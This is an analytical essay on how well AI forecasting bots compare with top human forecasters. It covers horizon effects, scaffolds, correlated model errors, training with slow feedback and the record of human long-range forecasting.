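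Liptay and colleagues compared bots that did their own research with the same models working from ready-made summaries, using 1,417 questions that all resolved within about eleven weeks. Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score improved from 0.153 to 0.131 when it did its own research, while the other three models' scores changed by 0.005 or less. To benefit from access to search, a model evidently has to be good at using it. Adding detailed forecasting advice to the prompt made no difference to the Opus bot when it did its own research.

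The best-known estimate of a good scaffold's overall value is about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Metaculus divided the 5 to 11 points per question that good scaffolds added in fall 2025 by the models' improvement of about 0.9 points a month, which gives roughly 6 to 12 months. The estimate may be too high because it uses the five highest scorers, who probably had some luck. But Astral Codex Ten wrote in July 2026 that the estimate was already about nine months old and that several people in the field thought it too low.

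FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) shows that the value of a scaffold depends on the model. The company, which sells its own bot's forecasts, ran the same models with the same prompts in its own scaffold and in the model developers' scaffolds. GPT-5.5 did better in its developer's scaffold, by 0.009 on a scale like the Brier score, but at about four times the cost. For Claude Opus 4.8, the choice of scaffold made no significant difference at the ordinary high setting.

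At Claude's maximum setting, FutureSearch's scaffold did slightly better than the developer's, entirely because of questions with longer horizons. The two tied on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days FutureSearch's scaffold had a Brier score of about 0.145, compared with 0.154 for the developer's (p = 0.03). FutureSearch's bot was about as accurate at two months as at one. The 60-day difference is one result among several comparisons, but it suggests that a good scaffold also helps at longer range.

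### Improving on the crowd's forecast

A bot in the Cup can usually see the crowd's forecast, so it can gain points by improving on that forecast even if it would do worse alone. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, studied this with 4,974 yes/no questions and four models that had no access to search. A simplified version of their method is:

combined forecast = g + λ × (f − g)

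Here g is the forecast of the crowd or market, f is the model's, and λ is the weight on f that would have worked best on earlier questions. If the crowd's forecast is 70% and the model's is 55%, a λ of 0.2 gives 67%.

The best model's Brier score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score, but combining the two gave a score 3.35% better than the existing forecasts alone (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%). On 1,173 later questions, the gain was similar in size but not statistically significant.

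Models helped most where few people had taken part. Their average weight was 0.20 in the quarter of markets and crowds with the least participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, a large real-money market, the gain was close to zero. The link with participation may not be causal, because small crowds may also get different kinds of questions. If it holds in the Cup, bots should help most soon after a question opens, when few people have answered.

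Tiwari and colleagues also found that showing a model the existing forecast roughly halved what it could add. Bot makers might therefore do better to have the model forecast first and use the crowd's forecast afterwards. Because these models could not search, the study provides little evidence about the value of research.

### Could bots win by leaning towards No?

In the spring 2026 bot tournament, 67% of yes/no questions resolved No, according to Metaculus. The share was close to that on Metaculus's main feed and was 73% in the Kalshi test. Nobody seems to have published the share for the Cup. Bot makers know about this tendency, and the prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the statement that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo.

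The tendency for questions to resolve No could be stronger at short range. If an event has a 40% chance of happening within seventeen weeks, and is equally likely to happen at any time, it has only about a 3% chance of happening in a given week. A bot that leaned strongly towards No would then look best on short questions. Question writers counter this by choosing events that seem uncertain, so it isn't clear how much the share of questions that resolve No varies with the horizon.

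Mantic's results allow a direct test of this explanation. It scored models on yes/no questions from a 2025 bot tournament, using this scale:

score = 100 × [1 + log₂(p)]

Answering 50% every time scores 0, and perfect foresight scores 100. In the previous tournament, 18.8% of similar questions had resolved Yes. Thinking Machines reports that answering 18.8% on every question would have scored 22.3, while the best model, which Mantic had trained for forecasting, scored 45.8. A forecaster who knew nothing about the individual questions could therefore have got almost half of the best model's score, but getting the rest required distinguishing between them.

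The test by Liptay and colleagues points the same way. They split the Brier score into parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − refinement

Uncertainty is the score a forecaster would get by giving every question the same probability, equal to the true overall share of Yes answers. Refinement measures discrimination, which a constant forecast lacks. The published figures imply an uncertainty of about 0.199. The Opus bot scored 0.131, about a third better than the best constant forecast. Much of that improvement may have come from recognising which kinds of events rarely happen, but that is a real forecasting skill.

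Leaning towards No also earns fewer points in the Cup than on an absolute scale, because rivals can do it too. Suppose 30% of questions resolve Yes, and two entrants know nothing about any of them. If one always answers 30% and the other 40%, the first gains about 2 points per question on the second, or roughly 110 over fifty questions. The August leader, laertes, had 660 points. A constant 30% would lose points against rivals who can judge which questions are more likely to resolve Yes.

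Using equal numbers of questions that resolve Yes and No removes the advantage of always answering No, because any constant answer is then right half the time. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) does this when checking whether a model can guess answers from a question's wording alone. But balancing penalises forecasters who have correctly learned that most questions resolve No. The same paper warns of a bias towards Yes in questions that a language model writes from news articles, because the articles mostly report things that happened.

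A comparison with a constant forecast would work better for the Cup. An analyst could calculate the share of short-range questions and the share of long-range questions that resolved Yes in earlier seasons, score each share as a forecast for the summer 2026 questions of the same range, and measure how far the bots and the leading humans beat it.

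## Why might long-range questions be harder for bots?

Nobody has shown that bots fall behind people as the horizon grows, but there are several reasons why they might. A weakness can explain the reported split only if it gets worse with the horizon and is worse in bots than in people. Most of the relevant experiments tested only language models, so concluding from them that bots lose to top humans at long range is an inference.

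### Small errors in a rate

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening in any month, and a forecaster puts the chance at 1%. On a one-month question this mistake hardly matters. Over T months, the chance that the event happens at least once is:

chance = 1 − (1 − monthly rate)^T

Over five years, the true chance is about 70%, while the forecaster's wrong rate gives 45%. If q is the true chance and p is the forecast, the forecaster's average loss on the logarithmic score, compared with someone who forecasts q, is:

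loss = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

The loss rises from about 0.004 for one month to about 0.13 for five years. On Metaculus's scale, which multiplies by 100, that is 0.4 and 13 points. The table adds a second forecaster, who is also wrong but closer, and supposes that the first is a bot and the second a person:

| Horizon | True chance | Bot (1% a month) | Person (1.5% a month) | Bot's loss in points | Person's loss in points |
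|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 2% | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Four months | 8% | 4% | 6% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| One year | 22% | 11% | 17% | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Five years | 70% | 45% | 60% | 12.7 | 2.4 |

The person's lead grows from a third of a point to ten points, although neither forecaster's monthly rate changes. (It doesn't grow forever. The bot's loss peaks after seven or eight years and then shrinks, because both the true chance and the forecast approach 100%.)

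The arithmetic puts whoever has the worse rate at a disadvantage, so it could just as easily favour bots. If bots had worse rates, they would also be slightly behind at short range, unless better research or faster updating made up for it. Over a Cup season, the person in this example leads by only about one point, far too little to notice among fifty questions.

Some evidence suggests that language models misjudge small chances, though mostly by overestimating them. In the November version of ForecastBench-Sim, Lee and colleagues asked 24 models about rare events in simulated cities. The events had an average chance of 1.5%, and the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. None of the models scored better than a constant forecast of 5% would have. Overestimating a rate also lowers a forecaster's score, especially on long-range questions. A forecaster who says 4% a month when the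 true rate is 2% loses 0.6 points over one month and 18 over five years.

But stronger models overestimated less, and the size of the bias depended on how Lee and colleagues asked for the forecasts. They also set reasoning to the lowest level wherever they could. A Cup bot that looks up how often something has happened would probably do better. On a five-year question, it can count how often such events happened within five years instead of scaling up a monthly rate.

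### Less to find

Bots do well on short-range questions partly because they read so much, and there is less to read about events further in the future. In the TimeSeek test on Kalshi, search helped language models much more just before a market closed than when it opened.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, offer a useful way to think about this. They split a forecaster's avoidable error into the part that comes from missing published evidence and the part that comes from misjudging the evidence found. With the Brier score, the split is:

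avoidable error = average of (a − b)² + average of (b − p)²

Here a is the best forecast anyone could make from everything published so far, b is the best forecast from what this forecaster found, and p is the forecast they gave.

For example, a week before the outcome, the published evidence might justify a forecast of 90% on half of a set of questions and 50% on the other half. Someone who hasn't read it can't tell the two halves apart, so their best forecast is 70% on every question, which makes their Brier score 0.04 worse on average. A year before the outcome, the evidence might justify 72% on one half and 68% on the other. Not having read it would then make their score only 0.0004 worse.

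A bot that reads everything would have a large advantage over that person when forecasting a week ahead and almost none when forecasting a year ahead. This is an inference from the formula, since Ye and colleagues did not compare bots with people. This explanation also fits the Cup best, because the available evidence can change a lot within a few weeks. However, it only explains why bots would lose a lead. To move ahead on long-range questions, people would also have to be better at turning limited evidence into a probability.

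Search can still help bots a month before an outcome. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models news articles that had appeared at least a month before each outcome, which raised their accuracy by 9% to 18%. Five short extracts gave nearly all of the benefit.

A bot may also have trouble when there is no answer to find. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, checked 150 attempts by advanced language-model agents at 30 live Polymarket questions. The errors they describe include overstating evidence, changing a probability without good reason, and treating forecasting as a search task. Searching may well turn up the answer to a question about next week, in an official schedule for example, but on a question about 2030 it will at best turn up somebody else's opinion.

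### Judgement and tacit knowledge

When forecasters have no more documents to draw on, they have to rely more on judgement, and de Neufville thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than people's. Language models lack what he calls tacit knowledge, the sense people get from experience of how things tend to go. A year before the summer 2026 Cup, he wrote that the best models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

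He now thinks this kind of judgement matters less than he had believed, because a bot has time for the analysis that people skip and can base almost every part of a forecast on historical rates.

De Neufville's argument is more convincing for questions about developments with no close precedent, though he doesn't make this distinction himself. A bot can work out how often governments of a certain kind have fallen within five years, but it has no similar record for predicting the effects of a new kind of technology. Such developments have more time to affect the outcome of a long-range question. It is unclear how much tacit knowledge helps people in these cases, since nobody has lived through them either.

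He lists several flaws in current bots. They have trouble reading some web pages, often because of JavaScript, and he expects this to be fairly easy to fix. He thinks misapplied probability, overconfidence and missed connections will be harder to fix but probably not impossible, and he points out that people have these problems too.

Any of the harder flaws could lower a bot's score more at long range, although de Neufville does not say so. Overconfidence is the easiest to quantify. A bot that forecasts 95% when the evidence justifies 90% loses about 2 points on average. If the evidence justifies only 70%, as is more often the case for a distant event, the same forecast loses about 32 points. So a bot whose confidence doesn't fall as the horizon grows would do badly. A bot that misses connections might also do worse over five years than over a week, because more events have time to affect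 one another.

Some misuse of probability may already be disappearing. Lee, Yang and colleagues noted in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that when a candidate had to lose an election race either by April or later, models often gave the two outcomes probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. De Neufville wrote in August 2026 that forecasting agents now understand that probabilities add up to 100%.

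### Trends that break

A trend that will probably continue for another week is much less likely to continue for five years. Extending trends too readily therefore hurts a forecaster more on long-range questions.

In tests of collapsing quantities, Merrill and colleagues found that stronger models did worse at the longest horizons. They also found that models can know about a possible break in a trend and still ignore it. Given Brazilian price data from the hyperinflation of the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, then decided to follow the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times too high. In a separate check, models correctly identified such crises in 46 of 48 cases.

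Telling the models what the numbers meant sometimes helped. Stronger models tended to forecast Covid cases less accurately than weaker ones when the data was unlabelled, with a correlation of −0.49 between capability and accuracy. The correlation became +0.39 when the researchers named the country and the starting date. Labelling the data made no difference for hyperinflation.

Part of the problem may come from the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Merrill and colleagues compared raw and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 100 artificial epidemics that grew quickly before an intervention brought them down. At the longest horizon, the assistant version's error was at least ten times the raw version's in 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This never happened on series that grew steadily without collapsing.

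In the November Freeciv games, as in the earlier ones, results exceeded the models' high figures too often, so the models do not simply expect too much growth. At the longest horizon, 56% of results were above a figure that the models had given only a 25% chance of being exceeded. In the historical measles data, the corresponding share at twenty weeks was 82%.

Merrill and colleagues did not test people, who also have trouble with fast growth. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. AI solved one. On that question, at least, human forecasters showed no sign of being better than AI forecasters at spotting a break with the past.

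### Slow feedback in training

Developers can train a language model to forecast by having it answer many questions and rewarding it according to how well its answers match the outcomes. This makes the model more likely to use the kinds of reasoning that earned high rewards. But developers can't calculate the reward for a question until they know the outcome, which takes days for a question about next week and years for one about 2031.

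Chandak and colleagues call waiting for events to resolve "too slow as a feedback loop". They used language models to write roughly 52,000 questions from already published news articles, and trained a small model on them. When the training included extracts from other articles, they were at least a month older than the outcome, so the horizon was about a month.

Other training has used horizons of days to months. Ye and colleagues trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events, with about four forecast dates for each and a median horizon of eight days. Guo and colleagues' stock-price models had horizons of up to about six months.

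Old long-range questions can't easily fill the gap. Lee, Yang and colleagues explain that a question is of little use for training if the model already knows the answer. Ye and colleagues started from a model released in July 2025, and their training forecasts ended in February 2026, which left a window of seven months. Asking the model to forecast from the viewpoint of 2021 wouldn't widen the window, because it has already read about most of the years since. To train on five-year questions in this way, researchers in 2026 would need a model that knew nothing about events after 2021, which would be far weaker than current ones.

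A single outcome is also weak feedback. In the monthly-rate example, the correct five-year forecast is 70%, but 30% of the time the event doesn't happen and the forecaster who said 45% scores better. It takes many outcomes to tell good reasoning from luck in training, and few five-year questions have resolved. Those that have often cover the same years, so one war or pandemic can affect many of them.

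People who build scaffolds have a similar incentive to concentrate on questions that resolve quickly. MiniBench is a series of such questions, generated automatically, and according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 54% of the bot makers in a Metaculus survey had found it useful for improving their bots.

Chai and colleagues tried to avoid the wait by rewarding the reasoning instead of the outcome. A second language model graded the first at each stage of its research on how well it chose searches, weighed sources, considered other scenarios, justified its probabilities and kept track of earlier findings. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, received a reward of −1. On 126 Polymarket questions from late August and early September 2026, this training improved the Brier score from 0.162 to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the market. On ForecastBench questions it improved from 0.192 to 0.151.

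Developers could in principle use the same method for questions about 2040, but it is unclear whether the grader could recognise good reasoning about them, because the researchers tested the method on short-range questions with known outcomes. They also found that attempts with detected reasoning errors picked the right outcome about as often as attempts without any. They take this as evidence that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning, but it could also mean that some of the errors don't matter much.

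Simulated worlds can also give quick feedback on long-range forecasts, because a computer can play out decades of game time in seconds. Lee and colleagues suggest training on them, but note that nobody has tested whether the skill would carry over to real events.

Training on short questions may also help with longer ones. After training their model, Chandak and colleagues tested it for contradictions in its forecasts on questions reaching as far as 2028, such as giving an event a 60% chance by 2027 but only a 50% chance by 2028. The model improved by 44% on a measure of how much a trader could win by betting against such contradictions. But consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, like those of the forecaster with the wrong monthly rate, who is perfectly consistent but 25 percentage points off at five years.

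People also get slow feedback on long-range questions. Someone who has forecast seriously for ten years has followed only a handful of five-year questions through to resolution, so it is hard to say whether slow feedback hurts bots more. Bots can learn from tens of thousands of scored questions, but this advantage is currently limited to short horizons.

### Errors that every run shares

Averaging several forecasts helps only if they have different errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how different they are, using 15 fairly small models and 529 quantities that one can only estimate roughly. Each model answered each question hundreds of times. If ρ is the share of the error variance that all runs of a model have in common, N runs are worth this many independent ones:

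effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For the typical model, ρ was 0.906, so thirty runs were worth about 1.1 independent runs. Averaging thirty runs reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by more than 70%. Letting the runs debate one another made them agree much more closely but did not change the shared error. Teams of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than teams of a single model, though no mixed team beat its best model.

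These were estimates of quantities, not forecasts, and the models were much weaker than those in the leading bots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made without search on 568 Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro contrasts this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, taken from earlier research.

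That contrast is misleading because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. If two people each picked 40% or 60% at random on questions decided by coin tosses, their errors would have a correlation of 0.96, even though their forecasts were unrelated. A better sign of shared error in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of Yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

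*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this problem by counting how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. Combining bots may therefore help less as they improve. It still seems worthwhile for now, since *AI forecasting in 2026* rates the evidence for combining three to seven varied runs from different model families as strong. However, Wilson found that teams of thirty or more bots did worse against the Pros than a team of the top ten.

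It is plausible that shared errors matter more at long range, but the only measurement at different horizons doesn't support this. Two runs forecasting next week may differ because only one found a news report, and averaging them helps with that. When the question is about the next decade, every run may start from the same mistaken picture of how the world works, which averaging would not correct. Johnson and colleagues repeated Claude Opus 4.8's forecasts of company accounts, and the typical difference between runs doubled from 0.03 one quarter ahead to 0.06 twenty quarters ahead. If companies' results vary by about 1 on that scale, averaging any number of runs would remove at most about 0.1% of the squared error at one quarter and 0.4% at twenty. Averaging would therefore hardly help at either horizon, and if anything it would help slightly more at the longer one.

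Shared errors are also a poor explanation for bots losing to individual people in the Cup. A person who forecasts alone has no other forecasts to average, so at worst the bot loses a benefit that the person never had. Shared errors matter more when bots are compared with a team, such as the ten Pros or the 39 superforecasters on ForecastBench, if people's mistakes really are more varied.

### Questions that depend on other events

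Long-range forecasts often depend on what happens in between. Whether a country will leave an alliance within five years may depend on who wins its next election. If X is the party's victory and Y is the departure, then:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y if X) + P(not X) × P(Y if not X)

A forecaster who can't judge how much one event changes the chance of another might get the second one wrong. In November 2026, Alexander reported that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The models seemed not to fully understand the concept. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, and the institute was working on a new benchmark that should give a better measure within months.

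In a newer result from the institute, based on the simulated worlds of the November Freeciv games, Lee and colleagues asked models for a forecast, told them one true fact about what happened later in the game, and asked again. When the fact should have changed the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but often by the wrong amount. On average the second forecasts were no better than the first, and no model beat a base rate calculated from other games without the new fact.

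Models did better when the condition was an intervention. In the simulated epidemics, all 23 models forecast the number of infections under vaccination better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and stronger models tended to do better. The models of 2026 can evidently take a condition into account, even if they misjudge the size of its effect.

Neither experiment included people, so the only evidence that top humans are better at conditional questions is the opinion of Alexander's experts. Being worse at conditional questions also doesn't necessarily make bots worse at long-range ones, despite what the formula suggests, because errors can cancel. Suppose the party has a 50% chance of winning, and the true chance of leaving the alliance is 40% if it wins and 5% if it loses. The overall chance is 22.5%. A bot that underestimates the election's importance might estimate 30% and 15%, which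 are both wrong but give the same overall chance.

The same bot would do worse after the election, when it should raise its forecast to 40% but raises it only to 30%. By then the question has a shorter horizon than it had at the start. A bot that is weak at conditional forecasting could therefore lose points by reacting badly to news, and bots have to react to news on short-range questions too.

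## How good are the best humans at long range?

Top human forecasters do clearly better than chance a year ahead, and on one slow-moving subject specialists have beaten simple base rates 25 years ahead. But hardly anyone, including the superforecasters and Pros who serve as the human benchmark for bots, has a scored record on forecasts five or more years ahead. Even if people are better than bots at such questions, both may be poor at them.

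### From one year to five

Tetlock's research began in the 1980s, when, as Harford tells it, highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock asked experts for probabilities on questions such as whether a country's economic growth would speed up, and published the results in the 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. The book showed that specialists struggled to beat experts from other fields, and that on some topics, such as changes of leader, they struggled to beat base rates. Many people misremember it as showing that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts.

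Tetlock later wrote that the experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser's review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives the size of the decline. Specialists' forecasts captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes at one to two years, and about 13% at what Tetlock called long term, mostly three to five years. For people forecasting outside their specialism, the figure fell from about 14% to about 13%. Accuracy fell only a little, but it had little room to fall because it was already low at one to two years.

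In Tetlock's later tournaments, the superforecasters were the most accurate 2% of participants. Most forecasts were made one to six months ahead, but some questions stayed open for over a year. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart of accuracy by forecast horizon from an unpublished report by Tetlock's project. It measures accuracy by AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

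About 375 days before questions closed, ordinary participants were close to 0.5, while superforecasters were well above it. The superforecasters were also about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. This is the best evidence that top forecasters keep their skill when forecasting a year ahead. It isn't conclusive, because only the longest questions had forecasts at 375 days, and those questions may have been easier.

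### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked small groups of experts to look 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024). The forecasters estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test. In 1997 they also estimated the chances of 40 possible secessions and border changes.

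The researchers chose these subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. Predicting who will be president of the United States in 25 years is hopeless, and predicting that Iceland won't build a nuclear weapon is too easy. Borders and nuclear status rarely change, but when they do, there are often visible warning signs first.

The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate forecast gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the change happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the base-rate forecast is harder to beat than it sounds.

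| Subject and horizon | Share that changed | Base-rate forecast | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

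On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error at 25 years was half that of the base rate. They gave an average of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% from the other forecasters. On borders, specialists had no advantage over the other forecasters at any horizon. Both groups beat the base rate by about a third at five and ten years, but only by about a tenth at 25.

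The commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* suggests that expertise helped on questions about nuclear weapons because the subject is technical enough to put even well-informed outsiders at a disadvantage. That seems plausible, since people who read the news can follow a border dispute, but few of them know how close a country is to enriching enough uranium for a weapon.

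The nuclear result rests on weapons tests by only three countries: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The study counts five positive outcomes at 25 years because it includes the Pakistani and North Korean questions from both 1988 and 1997. The 1988 group had four nuclear specialists and the 1997 group had eleven. Tetlock and colleagues report a significant difference between specialists and others (p < 0.001), but their test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate cases. Pakistan's tests settled five of them, so the real uncertainty is much larger than the p-value suggests.

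Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to round their answers to the nearest 10%, so 65% of the answers were zero. In a reply to critics, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they add that most of the questions were probably easy compared with questions about faster-moving events. The AUC for nuclear weapons at 25 years was 0.97 for specialists and 0.89 for the others, which is very high for forecasts that far ahead.

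People also mishandled rates, a kind of mistake that could hurt bots at long range. Someone who sees a 20% risk over five years and expects the risk to stay steady should give about 67% for 25 years. Most forecasters who started at 10% or more raised their later figures too little. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct arithmetic, which may partly explain their lead.

A single event could have reversed the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. On Metaculus's scale, a forecast of 5% scores about 9 points more than a forecast of 13% if no weapon is used, and about 96 points less if one is. No weapon was used, so the specialists look like the better forecasters. They may have been, but we can't tell from one outcome whether the true chance was 1% or 20%.

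### Why older forecasts don't fill the gap

Scoring more of the thousands of old forecasts may not make up for such a small sample. Muehlhauser tried it and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them.

Many long-range forecasts are too vague to score. One forecast from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. That came true in different decades depending on whether "wide access" means thousands of people or billions. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. One from 1967 was about how many Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but one of the two available sources counted only those 15 and older, and the two sources disagreed substantially anyway.

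Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. If half of someone's predictions came true, that person was well calibrated if they had been 50% sure of each, but badly overconfident if they had been 90% sure. There is usually nothing to compare the forecasts with, so someone who predicted only near-certainties, such as the world's population staying above five billion, would look highly skilled. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since in most cases nobody seems to have planned to check the forecasts.

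He commissioned a new study of several hundred forecasts made at least ten years ahead, but it treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. In 1978, for example, someone forecast that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The actual figure was close, at 58.5%, but the study marked the forecast wrong because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

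### A tournament built for long-range questions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided some of these problems by asking for probabilities from the start. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them superforecasters and some experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. It rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that persuaded others.

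The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was about long-term risks, but it also included nearer questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these, and that both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology.

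These results cover at most three years. Skilled forecasters beat ordinary people over that period, which is longer than in most tournaments, but the results don't show which group to believe about the rest of the century. With only 38 questions, a moderate difference between the two groups could also go undetected.

Forecasters can often answer a long-range question without considering every path events might take. The nuclear specialists of 1997, for example, didn't need to predict who would govern Pakistan, because most plausible governments would have faced the same rival in India. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that answers about the distant future are more like opinion polls than forecasts, because the number of conditions a forecaster has to consider grows exponentially with the horizon. That objection applies better to questions where each step could lead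 to very different outcomes.

### Everyone was too slow on AI

Top human forecasters and AI forecasters have both done badly at predicting AI progress. Alexander's example is that in summer 2026, both gave a 5% chance to AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven mathematical problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each, and people had solved only one of them by summer 2026.

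On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved another Millennium Prize problem, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The question was whether the equations always have physically meaningful solutions (Freiberger, *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, 2026). They don't, because the solutions can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). By early December, AI-assisted work had solved several of the Millennium Prize problems.

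On Metaculus's scale, a forecast of 5% for something that happens scores 139 points less than a forecast of 20%. That is more than three times laertes's lead in the Cup on 20 August. But if everyone forecasts 5%, nobody's peer score falls. A contest like the Cup could run for years without revealing a mistake that its people and bots share.

Most earlier forecasts also expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) collects monthly forecasts about AI from 339 experts, and 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Dan Mayland, one of the superforecasters, explains his reasoning on the Millennium problems in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) includes further forecasts, among them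 a survey of AI researchers. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) has stricter criteria, requiring the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast for AI solving a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | About 2054 (a problem of this kind) |
| Expert panel (median) | 2025 | 20.4% by 2030, 60% by 2040 (including substantial help from AI) |
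| Panel superforecasters (median) | 2025 | 20.5% by 2030 (including substantial help) |
| Dan Mayland | 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 (including substantial help) |
| 17 Metaculus users (median) | June 2026 | December 2035 (stricter question) |

Mayland's 2% for 2027 shows how much the wording can matter. He took "solved" to mean that the Clay institute had accepted the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. The September proof therefore can't count before late 2028, so his 2% will probably score very well, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before his deadline. The institute took seven years to accept the solution to the only problem solved earlier, so even the 2030 forecasts could resolve No.

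A remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems, which press reports later suggested was Navier–Stokes. His estimate was off by only a few months, though a rival company reached a solution first. Mayland had to decide whether the remark was serious or hype, and his forecast for 2030 was twice the median superforecaster's. He supposed that others had missed the remark or given more weight to the institute's rules.

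The pattern extends beyond mathematics. Todd found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters did correctly predict that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

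Alexander reports that some experts see no special problem here, and there is a reasonable case for that view. Events to which a good forecaster gives a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so one of them happening is little evidence of bad forecasting. The many other misses aren't independent, because nearly all depend on how fast AI improves in general. Todd says that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. That was sensible if both trends were equally likely, but it was bound to look too slow on a dozen questions at once if the faster trend continued.

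This explains one bad year better than several in a row. Alexander writes that top forecasters have been too slow every year, and if errors in either direction were equally likely, four such years in a row would happen only about 6% of the time. Todd also had not fully appreciated that, on many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. He says he corrected this mistake by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. So at least part of the error was avoidable, and the 5% forecast came more than half a year after that correction.

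### Does skill over months carry over to years?

Some skills that help people forecast months ahead, such as following the news closely and updating quickly, are of little use for forecasting years ahead. Knowing what changes slowly, and why, matters more. The nuclear specialists had such knowledge of one subject, and nothing suggests that they would have won a contest like the Cup.

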